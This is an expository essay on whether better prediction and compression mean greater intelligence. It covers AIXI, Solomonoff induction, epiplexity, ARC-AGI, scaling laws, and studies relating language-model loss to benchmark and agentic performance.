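The last sum is Solomonoff's prior, except that each program $q$ now takes the agent's actions as input and outputs what the agent would observe. The terms to its left add a goal and a search. The bracket defines success, and with a minus sign in front of it, the agent would use the same predictions to seek the worst outcomes. The alternating maxima and sums search through every possible course of action and every response to it. Even if perfect predictions required no computation, an agent with ten possible actions per step would have $10^{20}$ sequences of actions to compare when looking 20 steps ahead.

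Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) by its expected total reward $V^\pi_\nu$ in every computable environment $\nu$, and give simpler environments more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but this is not independent evidence that it is intelligent, because they derived the measure from AIXI, which maximises the same weighted sum. They justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. One can accept Occam's razor as advice about which explanation to believe and still doubt that success in simple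 environments should dominate a measure of intelligence.

### An ideal agent with a bad prior

The choice of universal computer adds only a constant to a predictor's total error, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can make an agent perform very badly. They take any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after a single deviation. They then choose a prior that gives this environment most of the weight. The prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

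An agent with this prior never learns that the threat is empty, because while it obeys, the threatening environment and the normal ones predict the same observations. In one version, the threat's weight stays at 91%. The expected reward from disobeying is then at most 9% of the maximum, so the agent obeys whenever it expects more than 10% from obeying. Its predictions of what it will actually observe may still be excellent. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not, in general, the results of actions it never tries.

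Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter measure is subjective because its scores depend on the computer chosen to define it. A suitable choice can give AIXI a score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or give any computable policy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Nobody has found a principled way to single out a natural computer on which to base the prior, so such priors are hard to dismiss as ones nobody would choose, even though Leike and Hutter call one of their own constructions unnatural. They note that making the agent explore more can reduce the problem, but exploration is a rule about how to act, which better prediction does not provide. The theory therefore supports the claim that an ideal predictor would learn almost anything it could observe, but not that it would know which actions to try.

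### Approximating the ideal

No program computes $M$ exactly, because no general method can tell programs that will run forever without printing anything further from programs that are merely slow. Running more programs for longer raises the running total towards $M(x)$, but there is no way to know how far below $M(x)$ it still is.

Neural networks can approximate ideal prediction in practice. Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), generated training data by running programs on universal computers and trained networks to predict the output. A network that does well across many such programs must learn to identify a new program from the first few symbols of its output. Transformers did better than the other networks in these experiments, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), but did worse on sequences of lengths that were not in the training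 data.

A predictor that is close to ideal on average can still do badly in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor whose average error, weighted by the prior, is a small number $\eta$. Its error in an environment $\mu$ can be of the order of $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, because that environment contributes only a fraction $2^{-K(\mu)}$ of the average. If $\eta = 0.001$ and the environment takes 20 bits to describe, the error could be about 1,000, and interesting environments take far more than 20 bits. The guarantee that ideal prediction gives for every computable environment therefore holds here only for the very simplest ones.

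Researchers dispute whether ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a finding that a model improved more from further training on examples it had predicted badly than on examples it had predicted well, as one would expect if it were revising how much weight it gave each hypothesis. This is weak evidence, since almost any learner gains more from its mistakes. Another paper states the opposing view in its title, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026).

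### What a limited observer can learn

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues examine what changes when that time is limited. Their clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is only a little over 256 bits, and an ideal predictor would soon predict the rest perfectly. But if the generator is secure, no program that runs in a feasible time can do noticeably better than guessing.

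Finzi and colleagues therefore apply the two-part code to data $X$ but allow only programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$. They give each part of the smallest total a name:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\ \text{within}\ T}\ \{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, what still looks random to that observer. The pseudorandom string has almost no epiplexity and close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy.

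They tested the distinction on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a fixed rule updates it based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. A language model had to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 updates. The loss quickly reached its minimum under rule 15 and hardly fell under rule 30. Under rule 54, it kept falling throughout training, and the model learned a great deal of structure. The three rules are about equally short to write down, so Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish these cases.

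A chess experiment bears more directly on capability. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which can be found by applying the moves in order. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer moves that could have led to it. The position-first models had a higher loss and more epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they matched the moves-first models at choosing the best move in chess puzzles and were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

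A higher loss therefore went with more transferable skill. This rules out comparing models by loss when their data differ. Two models can reach the same loss on different collections of text even though one has learned much more that it can reuse. The result does not refute the idea that lowering the loss helps, because the two groups of models were predicting differently ordered data. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes a similar philosophical point, that successful compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure but does not show which structure the compressor has grasped.

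The kind of data matters for the same reason. Finzi and colleagues estimate that web text contains more epiplexity than chess records or small photographs, and that over 99% of the information in the photographs is unpredictable detail. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why training on it gives models such broad abilities. However, Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value guarantees nothing about a particular task, because epiplexity does not measure whether the structure in the data is relevant to that task.

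### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained to predict human text could become more able than the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. Its author chose the primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With large primes, the line is easy to write, but no known practical method can predict the primes from their product on ordinary computers.

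Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper requires knowing what the experiment will find before doing it. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a detailed model of that person, even though the person makes the mistake without trying. An actor can accurately reproduce an error-prone person's mistakes without being error-prone. Similarly, a model could produce text with ordinary human flaws while having more ability than the text shows.

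*From Entropy to Epiplexity* quotes a similar point that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made in 2019 using a murder mystery. He argued that a model that can predict the murderer's name just before the detective reveals it must have worked out who the murderer was from the clues. The novelist may have picked the murderer before planting the clues, and so never had to solve the case.

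Finzi and colleagues tested this asymmetry and found that predictors can learn methods that the source of their data did not use. They gave a model a row of 32 cells with some hidden and had it predict the row after four updates of rule 30. The program that generated the data only applied the rule, but the model's results were consistent with a harder procedure, which tries every possible setting of the hidden cells and discards those that conflict with the output so far. In another test, a random process moved among eight symbols, and the model saw only part of the table of probabilities behind it. The model learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence, which the generating program never did.

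The same experiment shows the limit of the argument. The computing power needed to reach the lowest loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 possible settings, and 20 have over a million. Factoring products of large primes is even harder. A model that could do it would make better predictions, but if no feasible program can do it, training will not find one.

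Replies to Yudkowsky's post raise this gap between a task and a trained model. One calls the post a motte-and-bailey, an argument that defends a modest claim and then asserts a bolder one. The modest claim is that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and the bolder one, in the title, is about what the trained models are. Another reply points out that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of the score a particular system will reach. The modest claim is correct, and it refutes the idea that human text inherently limits models to human ability. How far above human ability a real model gets depends on its size, training and data.

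Sutskever's talk at the Simons Institute in August 2023, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, is often cited alongside these arguments, but it addresses a different puzzle. Developers train a model to predict text because they want it to do other things, and it is not obvious why success at one should help with the other. Sutskever's answer uses two files. Let $X$ be a huge collection of unlabelled text and $Y$ a small set of examples of the task that people care about. A good compressor $C$ does at least as well on both together as on each alone:

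$$|C(XY)| \le |C(X)| + |C(Y)|$$

If $X$ compresses to 1,000 megabytes, $Y$ to 10, and the two together to 1,004, the compressor has found 6 megabytes of structure that they share. The ideal compressor, whose output has the length $K$, misses nothing that any other compressor could find, apart from a constant. This is because it can simulate any rival by including the rival's program:

$$K(X) \le |C(X)| + |C| + \text{constant}$$

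Here $|C|$ is the length of that program. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network amounts to a search over small programs, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor. As evidence, he described OpenAI's 2020 work on a model that predicted images pixel by pixel. Versions that predicted pixels better also learned features that were more useful for recognising objects. The best version reached 99% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, though the method did not quite match the best alternatives on a harder set.

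The argument shows how prediction *can* help with other tasks, but not that it will. Sutskever acknowledged that the unlabelled data might be useless for the task, in which case the best compressor would gain nothing from them. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts a question after the talk that raised another difficulty, which is that the order of the data makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity but does affect how neural networks train. The chess experiment supports that objection, since reordering the same games changed what the models learned. In a separate interview that year, discussed in *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), Sutskever did argue that next-token prediction could surpass human performance.

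### Learning from very little

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to treating skill as intelligence. In 2019 he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how effectively a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new abilities. A model may have a low loss because its training data contained something similar to almost every text it has to predict. On Chollet's view, the low loss then reflects how much training the model has had, and a better test is a task it could not have trained for.

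Solomonoff's predictor would do very well by Chollet's standard, because it starts with no experience and makes few mistakes before it finds a simple pattern. The disagreement is about real models, whose final loss does not show how much data they needed to reach it. The prequential code is closer to Chollet's standard because it includes the errors a network makes while learning.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and then a new grid to which the solver must apply the rule. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve them by compression alone. Their system, CompressARC, is a network with 76,000 parameters that has seen no data before it meets a puzzle. It then works as follows:

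1. The network starts with random weights and converts random noise into probabilities for the colour of every cell in the puzzle, including the missing answer.
2. The software adds up the bits needed to specify the noise and the surprisal of the grids that the puzzle shows. The missing answer does not count.
3. Training adjusts the weights and the noise to make this total smaller, and repeats this 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes.
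4. The network's output for the missing grid is its answer.

The idea is that the shortest description of the visible grids will use the hidden rule, and that the same rule will fill in the rest. In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its position. After 50 steps, the network had copied the lines. After 350, it was colouring the outer boxes correctly, and by 1,500 it had essentially solved the puzzle. Liao and Gu found that the part of the noise that still carried information encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is very close to how a person would state the rule.

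| Method | What it learned from | Puzzles solved | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The one puzzle | 0.75% | Public evaluation |
| CompressARC | The one puzzle | 20% | Public evaluation |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% | Public evaluation |
| Brute-force search over rules | Nothing | 40% | Private evaluation |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private evaluation |

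CompressARC also solved 34.75% of the training puzzles, and its paper won third place in the ARC Prize paper awards (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). CompressARC's lead over the U-Net, which learned from the same data, is good evidence that a system can solve new problems without a store of knowledge.

It is less clear that compression alone explains the results. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to suit these puzzles, using the training puzzles as a guide. The network treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Its failures often reflect this design too. For example, it can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one. The total it minimises also leaves out the network's weights. Even at one bit each, these would take up 76,000 bits, while eight full-sized grids of 30 by 30 cells in ten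 colours take only about 24,000. CompressARC therefore searches for a short description among programs that its designers had already suited to these puzzles.

Chollet's definition counts such built-in knowledge as part of what a system starts with, so a fair comparison would have to allow for it. o3 scored much higher with the opposite approach, using vast training data and heavy computation on each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found that such scaling accounted for most of the progress, although the survey associates human-like reasoning with compression into reusable concepts.

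## How closely lower loss tracks higher ability

Sutskever's argument explains how learning to predict text could help with other tasks, but not how much it helps in practice. Base models provide the clearest evidence, because later training raises a model's scores on tasks and also specialises it in answering requests, so that it is no longer a general-purpose compressor. For this reason, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared only base models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*.

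### From a training budget to a loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a base model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The most widely used one has the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five quantities to the results of many training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It is an estimate of the floor under every predictor, but it comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, so it does not settle where the floor is.

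Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If developers divide a computing budget $C$ optimally between parameters and text, the loss above $E$ falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.3, the exponent is 0.15, and halving the loss above $E$ takes about 100 times as much computation.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that language models' loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, so developers had trained many early models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that the most important detail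 is how thoroughly researchers tune the training settings. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

These laws connect a budget to a loss. The connection from loss to ability needs separate evidence.

### Models that reach the same loss by different routes

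If loss determines ability, two base models with the same loss should do equally well, however they reached it. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tested this using checkpoints (copies saved during training) from OPT, Meta's family of open models with up to 175 billion parameters. Checkpoints with similar perplexity made similar predictions regardless of size, and models of every size learned the same things in the same order.

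In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that Transformers with the same loss performed alike on tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. The researchers kept the source of the text, the tokenizer and the network design fixed.

On some tasks, the models Du and colleagues studied showed an ability only after their loss fell below a particular threshold. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Du and colleagues redefined it in terms of loss, since a small model that reaches the threshold also has the ability. Sceptics had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step problem rises from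 70% to 90%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 3% to 35%, without any sudden change inside the model. Du and colleagues still found thresholds with measures that give partial credit. A drop in loss may therefore leave a particular ability unchanged at one point in training but improve it greatly at another.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the pretraining data determined the relationship between a model's loss on that data and its loss on other text and tasks. Model size, training settings and the tokenizer had little effect, and neither did replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a substantially different type of network. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence, meaning that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data are the same.

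A more recent paper, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), tested methods for getting more out of a limited supply of text. When the researchers plotted task results against bits per byte, runs with every method and model size fell on a single curve. The small models almost never solved the mathematics, trivia and programming problems, so the researchers measured loss on the correct answers to those instead. It is not very surprising that one loss predicts another, but the single curve also held for five tests of reading and common sense scored by accuracy.

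This is good evidence that lower loss causes greater ability in a base model and isn't just correlated with it. Researchers lowered the loss in several independent ways, and results on tasks improved each time. The evidence applies only when the data are the same. This limit fits the chess experiment, in which changing the order of the same games changed what the models learned.

Even if a single curve relates loss to task scores, the scores may not improve steadily as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to predict large models' task scores from small models' losses, and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. On some tasks, an ability appears suddenly, and on others the scores get worse as models grow. Lower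 loss therefore does not always improve every ability. This is still consistent with the correspondence between loss and ability, because two models with the same loss can have the same score on a task even if nobody could have predicted that score from weaker models.

Benchmark noise makes small differences even harder to interpret. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a standard model with seven others trained on altered versions of the same text. All seven had higher average accuracy than the standard model across five benchmarks, but ranking the models by loss gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

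### Comparing models from different developers

Someone choosing among existing models cannot hold the training data fixed, because developers train on different collections of text and mostly keep them secret. Huang and colleagues tested whether loss still tracks ability across such models. They compared 31 base models on 12 benchmarks in three areas, which were knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of matching text, using web pages for the first, code (mostly Python) for the second, and mathematics papers for the third. They used the newest text available, from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training.

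Huang and colleagues measured bits per character, because loss per token can be compared only between models that share a tokenizer, as models in one family usually do. They also gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens, because seeing more of the preceding text makes the next part easier to predict. They calculated the correlation between bits per character and benchmark scores. A correlation of −1 would mean the models lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

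| Benchmark | Text the models compressed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 12, averaged | All three collections, averaged | −0.93 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Web pages | −0.951 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Web pages | −0.881 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Web pages | −0.890 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Textbooks | −0.930 |
| DS-1000 (data-science programming) | Code | −0.946 |

Within each of the three areas, the correlation between average score and bits per character was about −0.95. This is a very close relationship, given that the models came from many developers and two of them had architectures that differed from an ordinary Transformer.

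However, the overall fit was typically off by 3.1 percentage points, so compression is a poor guide to which of two similar models is better. The models also ranged from about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. A wide range makes any shared trend look strong, so the correlation would probably be weaker among a few leading models of similar quality.

The correlation also depends on which text the models compress. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Exam scores correlated more closely with compression of textbooks than of web pages. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, scores correlated more closely with compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than of either alone.

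Training data can also raise a score without improving compression in general. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues found that these models assigned unusually high probabilities to the least predictable tokens in each benchmark question. They concluded that the models had probably been trained on training questions from two benchmarks and test questions from one, and left the models out of the mathematics fit. This was reasonable, though it improved the reported correlation. DeepSeek's coding models also consistently scored higher than their compression predicted, and the researchers speculated that private, task-specific data was the reason.

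In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with several newer coding models and at first found no clear correlation. Part of the problem was formatting. On one set of Python problems, the base model StarCoder2-3B gave 136 answers that contained no usable code. They therefore gave each model a little extra training, drawn from 4,995 examples, to make it answer in the right format, after which StarCoder2-3B gave only one empty answer. They also widened the tests to cover writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in many programming languages, and measured compression on 17 million characters of code from repositories created in 2024.

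After these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the *logarithm* of the score, so equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. If each reduction of 0.05 multiplied the score by 1.5, three reductions would raise a score of 10 to 15, then 22.5, then about 34. A linear relationship with the same first step would give 15, 20 and 25. On the logarithmic account, a small improvement in prediction raises the score more for a model that already predicts well. The curve has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

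Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 5.7% for the logarithmic fit and 11.5% for a straight line, but the first is an error in the logarithm of the score, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A short stretch of a logarithmic curve looks nearly straight, so both studies could be right about the models they tested. The relationship was looser for individual kinds of task, especially code repair, and for SQL, a database language that appears much less often than Python in the models' training.

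### A few decisive tokens

As with the page that ended in a one-token answer, the average can hide a large improvement even when the text and tokenizer are ideal. Suppose that a program of 1,000 tokens works only if one particular token is right, such as "<=" where "<" would cause an error. Raising that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 makes a model 50 times as likely to get it right, but lowers its loss by only

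$$\frac{\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.01}{1000} = \frac{3.91}{1000} \approx 0.004 \text{ nats}$$

Another model could instead reach the same loss by giving each token a probability about 0.4% higher, such as 0.502 instead of 0.5. It would still get the decisive token right only about 1% of the time. *Nexus* (2026), a paper about a training method, counts a difference in loss as non-trivial only if it exceeds 0.01 nats, more than twice the difference here.

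The mismatch between loss and ability is worse on longer tasks. If an agent produces 10,000 tokens and its success depends on ten of them, raising the probability of each of those ten from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of getting them all right from 0.1% to 35%, but lowers the average loss by only 0.0006 nats per token.

A model rarely improves on one token alone. Learning to choose "<=" correctly probably also helps it with many related tokens, which would explain why the curves are so tidy when the data are fixed. The example shows that a large gain in ability can come with a small change in loss, but not how often this happens.

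Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average with a quantity that reflects whether a model can find good answers at all. They consider a model that makes $k$ attempts at a question, after which a checker picks the best one. Let $\rho(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a complete answer $y$ to question $x$ in the data, and $\hat\rho(y \mid x)$ its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

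$$\mathrm{Cov}_k = \Pr_{y \sim \rho}\!\left[\frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\hat\rho(y \mid x)} \ge k\right]$$

This measure is the share of answers in the data that are at least $k$ times less likely under the model than in the data, so a lower value is better, despite the measure's name. If an answer has a probability of 0.2 in the data and 0.001 under the model, the ratio is 200. The model would probably not produce that answer in a hundred attempts, but probably would in a thousand.

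Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this method of repeated attempts to succeed, if the data contain good answers. RL probably depends on something similar, because it can reward only answers that the model produces. The loss reflects the average of the logarithm of the ratio, while the coverage profile reflects how often the ratio is very large, so the loss can improve while coverage gets worse. This sometimes happened as Chen and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about graphs (networks of points and links). When the models had many attempts, coverage predicted success better than the loss did.

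The same paper offers a reason why training on prediction works so well despite this. It proves that coverage can improve with less data than loss needs. For example, if a coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average, a sample of 500 tosses will probably contain no heads, and the model that best fits the sample will give heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss is infinite, because heads will come up eventually, yet it covers 99.9% of the outcomes. A model's loss can therefore make it look much worse than it is for practical purposes.

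### When perplexity favours the less accurate model

Long before modern language models, speech-recognition researchers noticed that better prediction did not always make recognition more accurate. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, a 1994 thesis, mentions reported cases in which the language model with the higher perplexity led to more accurate recognition. A recogniser has to separate likely words from unlikely ones, so the difference between their probabilities matters more than the exact values.

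Veličković and colleagues stated the problem mathematically in January 2026. Their proof concerns a simple task in which a Transformer has to copy a string of ones and zeros.

1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly and confidently, for instance with a probability of 0.999 for every correct bit.
2. Change one bit of the input. An earlier theorem shows that, for Transformers with most of the usual ways of encoding position, changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the predictions. In a long enough string, one bit is a small enough fraction.
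3. The model therefore still writes out the original string, which is now the wrong answer.
4. The wrong bit has a high surprisal, but the average over the whole string hides it.

With these numbers, the loss on the wrong bit is about 6.9 nats. The average loss per bit is 0.008 nats for a wrong copy of 1,000 bits and 0.0011 for one of 100,000, compared with 0.0010 for a correct copy. For long strings, a correct copy and a wrong one therefore have almost the same perplexity. The proof assumes that the model always writes the bit to which it gives the highest probability, and it doesn't show how common such inputs are. Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern, with more noise, when they asked Google's Gemma 3 4B to copy strings of zeros with and without a one at the end.

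Averaging is only part of the problem, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. The paper analyses a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and always gives its preferred answer the same probability $c$. Its loss is

$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Three such models show how the ranking can go wrong:

| Model | Confidence $c$ | Accuracy $a$ | Loss (nats) |
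|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 0.592 |
| B | 99% | 85% | 0.699 |
| C | 80% | 75% | 0.570 |

C, the least accurate of the three models, has the best perplexity, and B, the most accurate, has the worst. At B's level of confidence, a model would have to be right more than 87% of the time to beat A on perplexity.

B is overconfident, which is easy to correct. If each model's confidence matched its accuracy, the losses would be 0.500 for A, 0.423 for B and 0.562 for C, and the models would rank the same by loss as by accuracy. Pretraining rewards models for matching their confidence to their accuracy on text like their training data, so perplexity should be a good guide to ability on familiar kinds of text and a worse one elsewhere.

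In an experiment in the same paper, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether the number of ones was odd or even, saving a checkpoint every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. A benchmark with tasks unlike the training data may be closer to the second case.

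### Equal loss, different potential

People mostly use models after further training, and a base model's loss does not fully determine how well it responds to that training. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that, among models with the same pretraining loss, larger models and those that continued training after their loss had stopped falling tended to transfer better to other tasks. The paper's explanation is that many parameter settings give the same loss, and standard training methods tend to reach the ones that transfer well.

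The finding about size seems to conflict with the results of Du and colleagues, whose small and large models performed alike at equal loss. The results may differ because the effects in the 2022 study appeared mainly when the loss was already close to its lowest possible value. At that point the parameters can still change, but the loss no longer reflects any improvement.

Two studies from 2026 found exceptions without that condition. The method in *Nexus* changes only how training adjusts the parameters. In models of one and three billion parameters, it gave almost the same pretraining loss as ordinary training but better results on tasks. A change in training method can therefore improve ability with almost no change in compression, so the two are not the same thing.

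*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports cases where loss and ability rose together. Weight decay is a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The researchers pretrained versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, that differed only in this setting. The loss was 2.609 nats per token with the usual value of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3, and 2.706 with 1.0. Perplexity was about 10% higher with 1.0 than with 0.1. After further training on worked reasoning problems, both versions with higher loss did noticeably better than the one with the lowest. In three of the five groups of models the researchers compared this way, lower loss sometimes went with worse final performance.

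Longer pretraining can cause a similar problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B that had both been trained to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found that the parameters become more sensitive as pretraining continues, so any later change does more damage to what the model has already learned.

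These exceptions are real, but they are far smaller than the differences in ability between the weakest and strongest of Huang's models. They also come from small models. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for DeepMind's Chinchilla. A developer who uses more computing power to cut the loss substantially should still expect a better model, but one who picks a training method because its loss is 0.01 lower may pick the worse one.

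### Predicting which base model will make the best agent

Agentic capability is the hardest kind to compare with loss, because most base models cannot operate the tools that agents use. Several groups looked for a connection between the two in 2026, mainly because RL is expensive and developers want to know which base model to use before they start.

The software company Cursor came closest to a causal test with an experiment on a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters, described in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor gave three copies of the model small, medium and large amounts of further pretraining, mostly on code, then put all three through the same short fine-tuning and the same RL run. The copies with lower loss on Cursor's own code earned higher rewards in RL. Cursor also used perplexity on its code as one of several measures when choosing the base model for its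 commercial agent, Composer 2.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) examines the averaging problem in agents. The researchers, most of them at the chip company Nvidia, replayed records of leading agents successfully completing programming tasks. They ran each task's tests after every change to the code to find the decisive step, where the tests first passed. Then they measured how many bits per byte a base model needs to encode the action at that step, given everything before it.

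They did this for ten public base models and compared the ranking with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders are identical.

| Measure of the base model | Rank correlation with the finished model's score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | −0.394 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 0.091 |
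| RepoBench XFirst (completing code in large projects) | 0.830 |
| Bits per byte over all steps | 0.915 |
| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.964 |

For this purpose, loss on the right text was a far better guide than success on short programming problems. Concentrating on the decisive step improved the ranking slightly, correcting the order of two pairs of models. With only ten models, this is weak evidence by itself, though it is consistent with the averaging argument. The benchmark is also an imperfect measure. According to Cursor's report, OpenAI stopped publishing results on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory.

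Even at the decisive step, low loss does not reliably identify a correct action. Yu and colleagues also gave the models a choice between the successful action and three that had failed the tests. When they took the action with the fewest bits per byte as each model's answer, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.665 with the finished models' results. When they showed a model all four actions together and let it reason before choosing, the correlation rose to 0.867. Two actions can differ by a single character that decides whether the program works, and the rest of the text then accounts for most of the bits.

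Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, found a way to run base models as agents by presenting each task as a partly finished log of an agent's work, which the model continues. They tested checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. At the end of the second stage, it solved 10.15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the third, its developers added records of agents at work and lengthened the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the share rose to 27.30%. During the last third of that stage, it gained 4.35 percentage points, while its average score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09. The result does not separate the effects of the new data and the longer context, but it does show a base model becoming a much better agent while standard measures of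 its general ability hardly changed.

Other researchers predict scores on agentic tasks from test results instead of loss. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combines a checkpoint's scores on 20 benchmarks to predict how well it will use tools after a fixed course of later training. Each benchmark has its own weight, so the prediction can level off when the relevant skills stop improving, even if the average score keeps rising. *PACE* (2026) similarly predicts agentic scores from selected questions on inexpensive tests, on the grounds that agentic tasks draw on skills, such as planning and checking, that simpler tests already measure.

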